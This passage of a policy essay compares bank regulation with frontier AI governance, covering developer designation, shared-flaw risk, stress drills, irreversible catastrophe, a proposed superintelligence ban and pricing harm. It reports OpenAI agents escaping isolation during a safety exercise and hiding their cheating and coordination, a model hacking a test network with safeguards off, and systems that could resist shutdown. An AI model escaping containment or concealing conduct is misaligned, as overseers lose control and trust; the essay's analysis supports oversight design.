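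*Back to the Future* (2026), an update from the law firm Debevoise, describes the proposal as replacing the Biden administration's framework with much of the first Trump administration's. The council was still working on a final version in July, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026).

Yet the 2023 change led to no designations. American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* reports that the council has not designated a firm in more than a decade. A group of federal inspectors general found that the council's designations committee did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required quarterly meetings (CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026)). The council explained that it had not selected any company for review.

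Mehta takes the reversals as a sign that even mature designation systems follow political cycles. The committee's inactivity also suggests that officials of either party may never use a power that requires them to single out a company. An AI law could reduce both problems by putting its main threshold in the statute, so that large developers qualify automatically, as large banks do. Officials would then need to vote only on companies that the threshold missed.

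### Companies or models

Mehta proposes a tier of "Systemically Important AI Institutions". It would cover developers whose capabilities, concentration of computing power or role in other companies' products would make their failure or compromise dangerous to the wider AI ecosystem. Major computing providers would also face the strictest standards. A designated company's requirements would rise with its overall footprint, not just with the scores of one model. Mehta gives no formula for deciding who belongs in the tier, but would let courts review designations. The Capability Surge Index's main input covers only designated developers, so the index could miss a surge if officials left out a fast-moving company.

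Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) makes the fullest argument for regulating companies. They observe that a drug maker's actions do not usually make a drug more dangerous after it leaves the factory, whereas a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. They think AI developers are more like banks. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Two of its models might also be dangerous only in combination, if one had knowledge of biological weapons and the other could act by itself. A rule about the properties of individual models would not cover any of these risks.

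They also doubt that training compute is as easy to measure as it looks. Officials would have to decide whether to count failed training runs, or the computing power a developer used to generate artificial training data. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would be worse in one respect, because a developer could avoid regulation by not looking for those abilities.

The sample law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. This threshold would be fairly easy to check and would rarely need updating because companies change more slowly than models do.

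The European Union instead designates models. Its AI Act, as passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below that threshold if it has comparable abilities or impact. Anthropic's framework combines the two approaches by covering only developers that exceed the same compute threshold and either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending.

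The differences show up at the edges. Suppose four developers all sell their models in Europe:

| Developer | Largest model | Research spending | AI revenue | EU presumption | Ball and Ramakrishnan | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established leader | 3 × 10^26 | $10 billion | $20 billion | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Company running swarms of small models | 5 × 10^24 | $2 billion | $3 billion | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
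| Small lab with one large model | 2 × 10^25 | $200 million | $20 million | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Efficient newcomer with a dangerous model | 8 × 10^24 | $400 million | $100 million | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Ball and Ramakrishnan have the second company in mind when they point out that hundreds of small models working together may be as dangerous as one large model. On the fourth, they admit that they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread to companies well behind the leaders, although they would invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. The European Commission could designate the newcomer's model individually, but only if officials found out about it and chose to act.

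A developer could also try to split its research spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that bank regulators already have tests for treating companies under common control as one. This would also be hard to hide because there are so few companies at the frontier.

### Two kinds of systemic risk

A developer may be systemically important because many people depend on it. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine an AI system with hundreds of millions of users that handles billions of dollars of commerce a day. An attacker who hijacked the system could cause failures across the economy, even if the model had no catastrophic abilities of its own.

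Systemic risk can also come from a flaw that several developers share, even if none of the developers is especially large. Suppose five developers each have a 5% chance of a serious flaw in a given year. If their flaws are independent, the chance that all five have one in the same year is about one in 3 million. If the flaws would all come from one piece of software that all five use, the chance is one in 20. An examiner who looked at each developer separately would find a 5% risk in both cases.

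Mehta lists the AI equivalents of banks' loans to one another and the assets they have in common:

- shared model designs and checkpoints (saved copies of a model from its training);
- overlapping training data;
- common cloud and computing providers;
- the same safety tests and the same software for running agents;
- common tools from outside suppliers;
- staff who move from one developer to another.

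A government clearinghouse would watch for signs that these links were spreading a problem. Two such signs would be the same type of jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards) working on models from two or more developers within a reporting period, and several developers crossing a danger threshold at about the same time. The jailbreak test might produce constant alerts unless officials also set a minimum severity. Mehta acknowledges that bank regulators needed decades of reporting before they could measure connections between banks, and that comparable measurements for AI do not exist yet.

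Designation would also miss some weaknesses that developers share. A free tool maintained by three volunteers falls below every threshold in the table, but all the leading developers might use it. Officials would also need to map developers' suppliers.

### How the Fed tests a bank

The Fed's annual stress test of large banks has four steps, shown here with the 2026 figures:

1. The Fed writes a scenario. Unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall by 30% and commercial property falls by 39%, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed* (2026).
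2. The Fed projects the losses. The 32 banks lose nearly $708 billion between them.
3. It calculates how much capital would be left. The banks' combined ratio of top-quality capital to risk-weighted assets falls from 12.8% to 11.2% at its lowest point, as the Federal Reserve (2026) reports. All 32 banks stay above their minimums.
4. The result feeds into each bank's "stress capital buffer", an addition to its minimum capital, according to S&P Global (2026).

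A bank can therefore lose a lot of money and still pass if it has enough capital left. A bank whose capital ratio fell by four percentage points in the test would need a buffer of about 4% or more, on top of the 4.5% minimum.

In 2026, however, the Fed suspended the fourth step. The Asian Banker's *All 32 US banks pass Fed stress test* reports that in February the Fed froze the capital buffers at their 2025 levels until 2027 while it reviewed its models. The Fed still published the results, but no bank had to hold more capital because of them.

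### A stress test for AI developers

Mehta uses "stress-testing" in a common AI sense, attacking a single model to find its weaknesses, but the exercises Mehta proposes are closer to a bank stress test. They would simulate an insider stealing from a developer's internal agent, an attack on the software used in training, or a sudden rise in capabilities at several developers. Officials would measure how quickly people assessed the problem, how many adopted the fix, how long an intruder remained inside and how well the developer disclosed what had happened. Mehta would use the results to adjust safety requirements but does not set a pass mark.

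A full counterpart to the Fed's test needs one. Suppose attackers insert malicious code into a tool that four developers use to connect AI agents to other computer systems. In the regulator's scenario, the attackers hijack 2% of the exposed agents every hour until the developer disconnects the tool:

> Hijacked agents = exposed agents × 2% × hours until disconnection

Each developer reports how many agents use the tool, and the regulator runs an unannounced drill to time the response. A developer fails if it loses more than 10,000 agents, or if a hijacked agent could reach the files of an unreleased model. With invented figures, and no developer failing on the second ground, the results might be:

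| Developer | Exposed agents | Hours until disconnection | Hijacked agents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 | 8 | 16,000 | Fail |
| B | 200,000 | 2 | 8,000 | Pass |
| C | 50,000 | 9 | 9,000 | Pass |
| D | 30,000 | 15 | 9,000 | Pass |

Developer B has the most agents but passes because it reacts quickly. Regulators could limit Developer A to 50,000 agents on the tool until it passed another drill. With that limit, it would lose only 8,000 at its current speed.

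Even after that change, the four developers together would lose 34,000 agents. If public networks could cope with only 30,000 hijacked agents at once, the industry as a whole would fail even though every developer had passed. The regulator could discover this only by testing all four against the same scenario. A joint test would also expose backup plans that cannot all work at once, such as each developer planning to send its customers to one of the others.

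The limits and the 2% are guesses, and regulators lack anything like the Fed's long record of recessions to help improve them. But unlike the Fed, which cannot create a small recession to see how banks respond, an AI regulator can plant harmless code and time the developer's reaction.

A test for stolen model files would need a different pass mark, because nobody can reverse the theft. Suppose a model takes up one terabyte and a thief can send out one gigabyte a second. The theft would take about 17 minutes, so a security team that takes 30 minutes to cut the connection would fail. If the developer limited outgoing traffic from that system to 10 megabytes a second, the theft would take almost 28 hours and the same team would pass easily.

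Testing how banks use AI is separate from testing AI developers. The work of FSOC's AI Working Group is part of the council's efforts to keep the financial system resilient. If regulators tested whether a bank could keep operating after its AI supplier failed, they would learn about the bank's safety but very little about the supplier's.

### How a capability evaluation differs

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. In December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute published a test of OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the network had been through a security review and had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in without human help in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2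 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result is strong evidence of the model's hacking ability, but it does not show how fast OpenAI would notice misuse of the model or whether the company could stop a thief from taking the model's files.

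A test with the safeguards off could still help a regulator write a stress test. A thief who had the model's files could probably remove the safeguards, so the test is a reasonable guide to what the thief would gain. The regulator could then add defenders and time them. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now, which a stress test can help them do.

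### Entrenchment and the promise of a rescue

Critics of designation worry that it helps large companies stay large. If complying costs $50 million a year, that is 0.5% of a $10 billion research budget but 5% of a $1 billion one. Mehta would protect small companies by concentrating the burden on the biggest developers, as would Ball and Ramakrishnan. That helps a start-up, but not a growing rival that has just crossed the threshold. Requirements that increased gradually with size would treat that rival more fairly, and would give companies less reason to hold their spending at $999 million to stay under the threshold.

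Designation can also put large companies at a disadvantage. FSOC's 2026 proposal gives this as a reason to regulate activities first, since rules for a single firm may distort its competition with others. The same approach would suit some AI risks. For example, a rule on how to secure agents could apply to anyone who runs many of them, designated or not.

A second worry is that investors will take designation as a sign that the government will not let a company fail. They may then lend to it at lower rates and watch its risks less closely. Congress anticipated this problem in finance and made ending the expectation of government rescues one of FSOC's purposes. In AI, a public rescue could pay a developer's debts but could not stop a dangerous model that had already spread. A law could state that designation reflects the danger a company poses to others and gives its investors no guarantee.

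Such a clause might not be believable if hospitals, banks and government offices all relied on the same model, because officials might hesitate to shut it down even when it was dangerous. Mehta proposes that AI developers write plans for shutting down or retiring a model, similar to the "living wills" in which large banks explain how regulators could close them safely. The plans would reveal who depended on the model. A regulator could test a plan by having major customers work without the model for 72 hours, the longest that ARI's proposed emergency order could last without a court's approval.

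## Whether anything can absorb the loss from an AI catastrophe

Bank regulators accept that some banks will fail, and they decide in advance who takes the loss. The owners lose money first, then other investors and the deposit insurance fund, while the central bank lends to contain any panic. The economy usually recovers within a few years. A lethal engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of human control over AI might leave nobody to take the loss and no chance to recover. If so, arranging in advance for losses to be absorbed, which is the central tool of bank regulation, would not work for the most serious AI risks.

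An AI catastrophe might cost more than anyone could pay, which is a larger difficulty than the judgment-proof problem, where a developer cannot pay but a richer party could. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* expects private insurers to handle catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, with some strain. It considers a collapse of critical infrastructure or a biological attack almost uninsurable. Governments have often covered what insurers won't, including terrorism and nuclear accidents, partly because they would have to help the victims anyway. Trout concedes that this financial reason does not apply to existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival, because governments could not pay for those either.

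### Losses that money can and cannot repair

Two Federal Reserve employees, writing in their own names, give the most exact version of the objection. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, start from a property that makes capital useful:

> ρ(X + m) = ρ(X) − m

Here ρ measures the risk of a bank's position X, and m is an amount of capital. Each extra dollar of capital offsets a dollar of loss, no matter which loan caused it. Safeguards on an AI agent are not interchangeable in this way. Hours of human review cannot replace missing backups, and a kill switch helps only if someone notices the problem in time.

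Nagaraj and Lee also argue that capital makes sense only for losses that money can later repair. Their examples of irreversible harm include leaked data and a payment that nobody can recover. The payment is a poor example, since a bank could repay the customer in full from its reserve even if the original money never returned. Whether anything can compensate the victims matters more than whether the action can be undone. Money can compensate the victims of many irreversible AI harms, but not the victims of human extinction.

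Their argument works better for controls that detect and repair damage. They adapt the standard formula for loan losses, so that expected harm is the chance of a harmful action, times its severity, times its reach. Detection and repair reduce the severity:

> Remaining severity = original severity × (1 − chance of detection × share repaired)

Suppose an agent deletes customer records. Staff have a 90% chance of noticing in time and can then restore 80% of the data, so on average 28% of the harm remains. If the agent instead publishes the records, nobody can make them secret again, so all the harm remains even if staff always notice.

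Nagaraj and Lee prove that no amount of spending on detection and repair can satisfy a strict limit on harm of this second kind. The proof assumes that reviewers cannot stop the action before it happens. That assumption is realistic for an agent that acts in seconds, but less so for one that must wait for a person to approve each dangerous step.

### Making owners careful and buying time

Capital also gives a bank's owners a reason to be careful, because they can lose it. The threat of losing a reserve gives an AI developer's owners no further reason to be careful if the catastrophe would kill them too, but a charge they pay beforehand can still influence them. Under Chatwell's scheme, a developer with a risky model has to lock up more of its revenue now, whether or not a disaster ever happens. A capital requirement can therefore still encourage caution, provided someone can estimate the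 risk well enough to set the charge.

Chatwell defended the reserve as a means of pressure in reply to a reader named Mordechai. Mordechai had written that banks hold capital because they create direct financial risks, whereas people worried about misaligned AI mainly fear extinction and the loss of livelihoods. Chatwell accepted the point and acknowledged that a career in banking had probably shaped the proposal's focus on money. Chatwell also preferred a compulsory reserve to fines, because companies would be reluctant to save for fines they might never have to pay.

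The reply defends the reserve as an incentive, but not as protection against extinction. Money is also not the only way to put pressure on developers, as the export controls on Anthropic's models showed.

Capital's remaining function is to give regulators time to act. When the small bank in the opening example lost 10 of its 12 in capital, regulators could step in while it could still repay its depositors. An AI developer might get a similar warning from a near miss, such as an agent that escapes a test environment and does little damage. But a small failure may not come before a fatal one, and if it does, the developer has to notice it. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had broken out in July, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

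### Small risks taken many times

If a catastrophe can't be reversed, a risk that looks tolerable for one release can become intolerable over many. Suppose each release carries an independent 0.5% chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe. Over 40 releases, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.995^40, or about 18%. Ten developers would reach 40 releases in a year if each released four major models.

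| Chance of catastrophe per release | Over 40 releases | Over 200 releases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 4% | 18% |
| 0.025% | 1% | 5% |

After an ordinary accident, a reserve can pay the victims and the developer can fix the fault before the next release, but there would be no next release after a final catastrophe. Even a $1 trillion reserve would not reduce the risk of such a catastrophe unless the cost of funding it made developers more careful. Keeping that risk to 1% over 40 releases would require a risk of about one in 4,000 per release.

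The calculation assumes that each release carries the same risk, independent of the others. If the 0.5% were instead the chance that all the models share one fatal flaw, which the first release would reveal, the total would stay at 0.5%. If more capable models are more dangerous, the total could be well above 18%. Nobody has measured the risk per release, so the table only illustrates how quickly small risks add up.

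### Where Mehta admits the comparison fails

Mehta wants safety requirements that work like capital ratios, but concedes four differences between AI and banking:

- A bank's assets must equal its debts plus its capital, so an auditor can look for a gap. AI capability has no such identity to check.
- A bank's lenders can charge more as it looks weaker. No market continually reprices the risk that a developer creates.
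- A central bank can flood the financial system with money in a crisis. No equivalent exists once a misaligned system has spread.
- Lending booms last for years, while AI capabilities can surge within weeks or a few quarters, which leaves supervisors less time to think.

The catastrophe bonds that AI Frontiers proposes could partly fill the second gap by putting a price on each developer's risk. A developer's share price is no substitute because it mainly follows expected profits and might rise as a model becomes more dangerous.

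Mehta also warns that the scheme could create false assurance by importing banking's ratios and tiers without the conditions that make them work. To address this, Mehta proposes copying the function of each banking tool rather than its form, and treating the scores as instruments that might prove wrong in pilot exercises.

That is a fair answer for part of the scheme. A drill with a simulated thief can show that a developer with good scores still responds slowly, but no drill can establish that a robustness score of 0.75 is enough to prevent a catastrophe. The word "buffer" is also misleading, because Mehta's controls do not pay for any damage. An official told that a model "meets its buffer requirement" might reasonably think that someone has set aside money for the loss. Calling the requirements "safeguards" would avoid this confusion.

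### Staged release and isolation

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a small group before releasing it to everyone else. This works well for frequent, visible faults. If a model gives dangerous medical advice once in a million requests and handles ten million requests in the first stage, the developer can expect about ten cases to study before most customers have access.

A staged release offers much less protection against one determined user. Suppose one of a model's 100 million future users wants to build a biological weapon. A first stage open to a random 1% of users has only a 1% chance of including that person. The developer could admit only trusted users at first, but it would then learn little about misuse. A staged release also cannot contain a model that escapes while the developer is still testing it.

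Isolation covers that earlier period. A model with no connection to outside systems cannot attack them or send away copies of itself, as long as the barrier holds. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that over a thousand OpenAI agents got out of isolation in July during a safety exercise and tried to hide their cheating and coordination. Isolation also can't stop a person from reading a dangerous answer and acting on it elsewhere.

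A company could divide its agents among separate networks to limit the damage from one failure. If 1,000 agents work in ten equal groups, a hijacker who cannot cross between groups reaches at most 100. But Nagaraj and Lee point out that this does not protect against a fault in the model that all the agents share. Such a fault could make all 1,000 go wrong at once. Running different groups on different models would help, but it costs more and the models might still share weaknesses.

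### Shutdown and stronger defences

Shutting a model down can contain harm that builds up gradually on computers the developer controls. This works best alongside a limit on how fast the model can act, which gives people time to respond, much as capital does at a bank. If an agent can move at most $50,000 an hour and staff stop it after ten hours, the loss cannot exceed $500,000, but it could reach $16.8 million if they take two weeks.

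A limit on speed, however, is useless against harms that need only one action. Shutting down the original model does nothing about copies on other people's computers or a virus that someone has already released. A system that could resist its operators would defeat the safeguard completely.

Stronger defences in society are the closest equivalent to bank capital because they reduce the damage after something has gone wrong, whichever developer caused it. Mehta proposes standing groups of experts on cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and theft or sabotage. These groups would agree on emergency plans beforehand and work independently of the developers whose reports they receive.

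For a pandemic, defences might include early detection, vaccines and cleaner indoor air. If each infected person would otherwise infect two others, measures that prevent 60% of infections reduce that number to 0.8, so the outbreak shrinks. Measures that prevent only 40% reduce it to 1.2, so the outbreak still grows, but more slowly. Such defences could help humanity survive some catastrophes that might otherwise end it. They take years to build, and would be much weaker against an AI system that could outwit the defenders.

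### The case for a limit or a ban

If none of these substitutes can absorb a final loss, the remaining option is to prevent it. Nagaraj and Lee favour limiting how many systems depend on one model and removing an agent's ability to take a catastrophic action, for example by never giving it the necessary permissions. In their mathematical model, removing a dangerous ability also protects against more capable future attackers, while detection has to improve as attackers do.

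Others would ban the most dangerous systems. On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill would outlaw systems that outperform people in most cognitive tasks, as well as systems that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on systems trained with at least 10^25 operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

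Sanders compared AI development to racing towards a cliff, where easing off the accelerator is not enough and "you hit the brakes". Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several employees of leading AI companies, including an OpenAI safety researcher, endorsed his bill. The maximum prison sentence would be 20 years, which Sanders and Casar liken in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

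The repeated-risk calculation is the best argument for stopping. If each release carries a 0.5% risk of catastrophe, halting after ten releases instead of 40 would cut the total risk from 18% to about 5%. But if developers abroad made half of the other 30 releases, the total risk would still be about 12%. The bill would therefore direct the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence everywhere.

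Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. That objection is weak if the harm would be final, because nobody could act on the evidence afterwards. Reason's objection to the bill's scope is stronger. The bill also prohibits any system with even one listed trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and one of those traits is the ability to automate AI research. Its sponsors have said today's models can already do this, so the bill would outlaw models people now use. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

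Casar now wants a "skinny bill" in the next Congress, aimed at AI that designs and builds better AI, and he thinks it might attract Republicans. OpenAI's leaders have proposed a limit on capability that rises as safeguards improve, which would be even milder.

A narrow ban would leave insurance and reserves to deal with harms that society can recover from, but it would still depend on officials recognising a forbidden system before anyone finished building it. The new department would have to monitor frontier models throughout development, so even a ban would need supervisors with access to the companies' private work.

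## Whether AI harm can be measured in money

A reserve or an insurance policy could still cover AI harms that society recovers from, but someone would have to decide how large it should be. Bank regulators start from a loss distribution, which gives the chance of a loss of each size over a set period. The losses have to be measured in money, because the capital that covers them is money. For frontier AI, people disagree about how likely the harms are and how much money to count for each one.

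### Value at risk and expected shortfall

The Basel Committee's *Market risk terminology* defines two ways to summarize a loss distribution. Value at risk is the worst loss a firm can expect over a set period at a chosen level of confidence. At 99.9% confidence over one year, losses would exceed it in only one year in 1,000. Expected shortfall is the average of the losses that exceed value at risk.

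Suppose next year could go in 1,000 equally likely ways. A developer causes no loss in 990 of them, a $1 billion loss in nine and a $500 billion loss in one. Value at risk at 99.9%, the largest loss in the 999 mildest cases, is $1 billion. Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 0.1% of cases, is $500 billion. If the worst case were $5 trillion instead, expected shortfall would rise tenfold but value at risk would stay at $1 billion. A reserve sized by value at risk could therefore fail to account for the disasters that worry people most about AI.

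Expected shortfall works well for routine failures. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) scores the risk of an AI agent's work by giving 60% weight to the average risk of its actions and 40% to the expected shortfall, which is the average risk of the riskiest fifth. An insurer with thousands of claims could check whether such scores predict losses, but nobody could check a score for catastrophes that way.

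### How much depends on the tail

A common model for disaster losses is the Pareto distribution, in which most losses are near the minimum and a few are enormous:

> Chance that a loss exceeds x = (m ÷ x)^a

Here m is the smallest loss that counts, and a is the tail exponent. The lower a is, the more often huge losses occur. Setting the chance to one in 1,000 gives a loss of m × 1,000^(1/a), and the answer changes enormously with a:

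| Tail exponent a | Loss exceeded once in 1,000 | Expected shortfall | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10m | 15m | 1.5m |
| 2 | 32m | 63m | 2m |
| 1.5 | 100m | 300m | 3m |
| 1 | 1,000m | Infinite | Infinite |
| 0.8 | 5,600m | Infinite | Infinite |

If there is one loss a year and its size follows a power law with a minimum of $10 million, the 99.9th percentile of annual losses is about $320 million when the tail exponent is 2 and $56 billion when it is 0.8.

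An infinite average means that the average of the losses so far never settles, because sooner or later a new record loss raises it again. Real losses can't be infinite, so their average is finite, but any estimate of it depends on a guess about the largest possible loss. With a at 0.8, raising that maximum from $10 trillion to $100 trillion raises the average from about $600 million to nearly $1 billion.

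A heavy tail also makes losses harder to insure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that losses from AI agents could become heavy-tailed if developers make little effort to control extreme risks, and that spreading risk over many policies could then stop working. An insurer with ten independent policies needs about four times the capital it needs for one when the tail exponent a is 2, but about 18 times when a is 0.8. At 0.8, each policy therefore needs more capital in a pool than it would alone.

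### Why data would not settle it

The usual estimate of *a* has a standard error of about *a*/√*n*, where *n* is the number of losses. If 25 AI disasters gave an estimate of 1, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.4. With a minimum loss of $10 million, the 99.9% figure could be anything from $1.4 billion to $1 trillion. Narrowing the range for *a* to between 0.9 and 1.1 would take nearly 400 disasters, and the highest plausible 99.9% figure would still be four times the lowest.

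Data on even 400 disasters would help predict the next one only if the same process produced them all. Frontier models change within months, and a long record of AI-assisted fraud would be little help in predicting an engineered pandemic. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) concludes that insurers can set the relevant figures for AI catastrophes only by analogy, such as with cloud outages or attacks on software suppliers. The figures would then depend largely on which analogy insurers chose.

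### When banks modelled their own accidents

Banks have tried to estimate losses like these as part of operational risk, which covers fraud, hacking, failed systems, fines and similar problems, but not bad loans or trades. Under the Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches*, a bank could use its own model to set its capital for these losses if its supervisor approved. The model had to meet a standard comparable to 99.9% confidence over one year. The bank needed at least five years of its own loss records, or three when it first adopted the approach, and had to add outside data and experts' scenarios.

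Five years of records cannot show what happens once in 1,000 years, so the banks had to extrapolate. The Committee warned in its rules that estimates based mainly on past losses could be unreliable for a business with a heavy tail and few observed losses, and it let banks rely more on scenarios in such cases.

In March 2016, the Basel Committee proposed abolishing the models. Its *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) blamed their complexity and the wide range of modelling practices, which made banks hard to compare and had "eroded confidence" in capital ratios. The Committee confirmed the decision in December 2017. *Finalising Basel III* (2017) added that capital requirements had been too low to cover some banks' losses in the financial crisis, and that the sources of such losses, including fines for misconduct, were hard to predict with internal models. The Committee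 objected that the models had produced inconsistent and sometimes too low figures, but neither document claimed that a 99.9% figure was impossible to estimate.

The replacement multiplies a measure of the bank's income by a factor that reflects its own losses over ten years. Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope (2016) found in *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach* that the formula did not respond properly when a bank's risks changed. Peters and two co-authors (2016) called it unstable and wanted to keep internal models but standardise them. According to *Op risk modelling to survive move to SMA*, banks still planned to reuse their internal models for "Pillar 2", the extra capital that supervisors set for each bank.

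The critics' objection would be stronger for AI, because a charge based on a developer's income and past incidents would barely change if the developer replaced a harmless model with a dangerous one. But a developer's own estimate of its catastrophic losses would be based on far less data than a bank's was, and the developer would have the same incentive as the bank to report a low number.

### Estimates of AI-enabled cybercrime

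Cybercrime is the easiest place to start, because attacks are frequent and most of the damage is financial. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack. One covers ransomware gangs that lock up the files of small and medium-sized businesses and demand payment. Without AI, the estimated yearly damage is:

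> 10 gangs × 200 attacks each × 6.4% success × $0.8 million per success = $102 million

The 6.4% comes from multiplying the chances of completing each step, such as getting into the network and copying the data. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited then estimated how much AI would raise each number. They gave a best guess and a range for attackers whose AI could solve increasingly difficult hacking problems, then discussed and revised their answers.

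This took about 50 estimates from each expert for a single kind of attack. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues used a language model to simulate five invented experts. They compared the model's answers with the human experts' on the ransomware case. The two sets of answers were close on the chance that each step would succeed, but not on the number of attackers or the damage. The humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the model's.

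Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. A capital rule would also need an estimate of the loss in a terrible year, but these numbers are expected yearly losses. Damage per attack probably has a fat tail, which the paper does not model separately.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) estimates how much worldwide cybercrime damage would rise if the public could use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, over the internet. Starting from about $500 billion of damage a year, the paper estimates $68 billion of additional harm. About 73% of the additional harm comes from common attacks such as phishing, where AI might also help defenders.

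The $500 billion is itself very uncertain, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. (Victims reported only $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI in 2024.) Since the result rises in proportion to the starting figure, the range is wide:

| Cybercrime damage without AI | Added harm, with no help from defensive AI | Added harm, if defensive AI cancels 75% of the increase in common attacks |
|---|---|---|
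| $100 billion | $14 billion | $6 billion |
| $500 billion | $68 billion | $31 billion |
| $1 trillion | $136 billion | $61 billion |

Even this understates the uncertainty, because Anterola and colleagues chose the attack volumes and success rates themselves. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to give any number. Existing tests mostly measure whether a model can help with planning and laboratory knowledge, and no agreed tests cover the later stages of stabilising and spreading a pathogen.

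### What insurers will estimate

Insurers already estimate the cost of disasters that have never happened. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) describe how the US Treasury requires this for terrorism. Each year the Treasury writes a detailed scenario, and all but the smallest insurers in the market must estimate what they would have to pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a fuel-laden cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. In one modelled attack on nuclear power plants, losses exceeded $240 billion.

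Carpenter and colleagues propose the same exercise for AI. They point out that a pandemic or a power failure would cause many of the same losses whether or not AI was involved, so insurers would not have to start from nothing. The terrorism programme costs only $4–7 million a year. But its insurers estimate the damage from a scenario on the Treasury's assumption that it will happen, and a capital rule also requires an estimate of how likely the scenario is.

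Many insurers would rather not cover AI at all. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording, has written exclusions for generative AI that insurers can add to general liability policies, and the insurer W. R. Berkley has filed its own exclusion. Other insurers cover particular AI problems. Munich Re, for example, has insured customers since 2018 against models that become less accurate over time.

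An insurer that can measure a risk may still exclude it because covering it is unprofitable or because it wants to sell that cover separately. The kinds of AI risk insurers cover are better evidence of what they can measure. Insurers compete to cover one customer's faulty model, but they struggle to cover a flaw in a widely used model that would produce claims from thousands of customers at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one company but could not readily price "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

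### Asking experts about extinction

The only numbers for the most extreme outcomes come from opinion. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers led by Katja Grace, the median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The median "superforecaster", a person with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 0.38%. The two groups still disagreed this much after months of exchanging arguments.

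A fee like the one Trout proposed, with experts estimating the probability of extinction, would be about eight times higher if officials used the AI experts' estimate rather than the superforecasters'. Officials would still need a dollar figure for extinction to multiply by that probability.

### Putting a price on deaths

Governments put a price on deaths, within limits. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $140 to remove a one-in-100,000 risk of dying. Together they would pay $14 million to prevent one expected death, and economists call that amount the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation uses roughly $14 million to decide, for example, whether a safer road is worth its cost.

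The method still works for a fairly large accident. At $14 million each, 50 deaths come to $700 million. That is close to the standard in California's SB 53, which defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. Even here, people can object that willingness to pay depends on income, so a figure based on each country's own residents would make a death in a poor country count for less.

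The method makes much less sense for a global catastrophe. At $14 million per death, ten million deaths would come to $140 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. The deaths of everyone alive would come to about a thousand years of world output, which nobody could pay or receive. The $14 million figure is based on what people give up for a slightly safer life that otherwise goes on as before. Someone who would accept $140 to face a one-in-100,000 risk of death would not accept $14 million to die for certain. The method also leaves out future generations, who would never exist and cannot say what they would pay to prevent that.

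### Control, power and institutions

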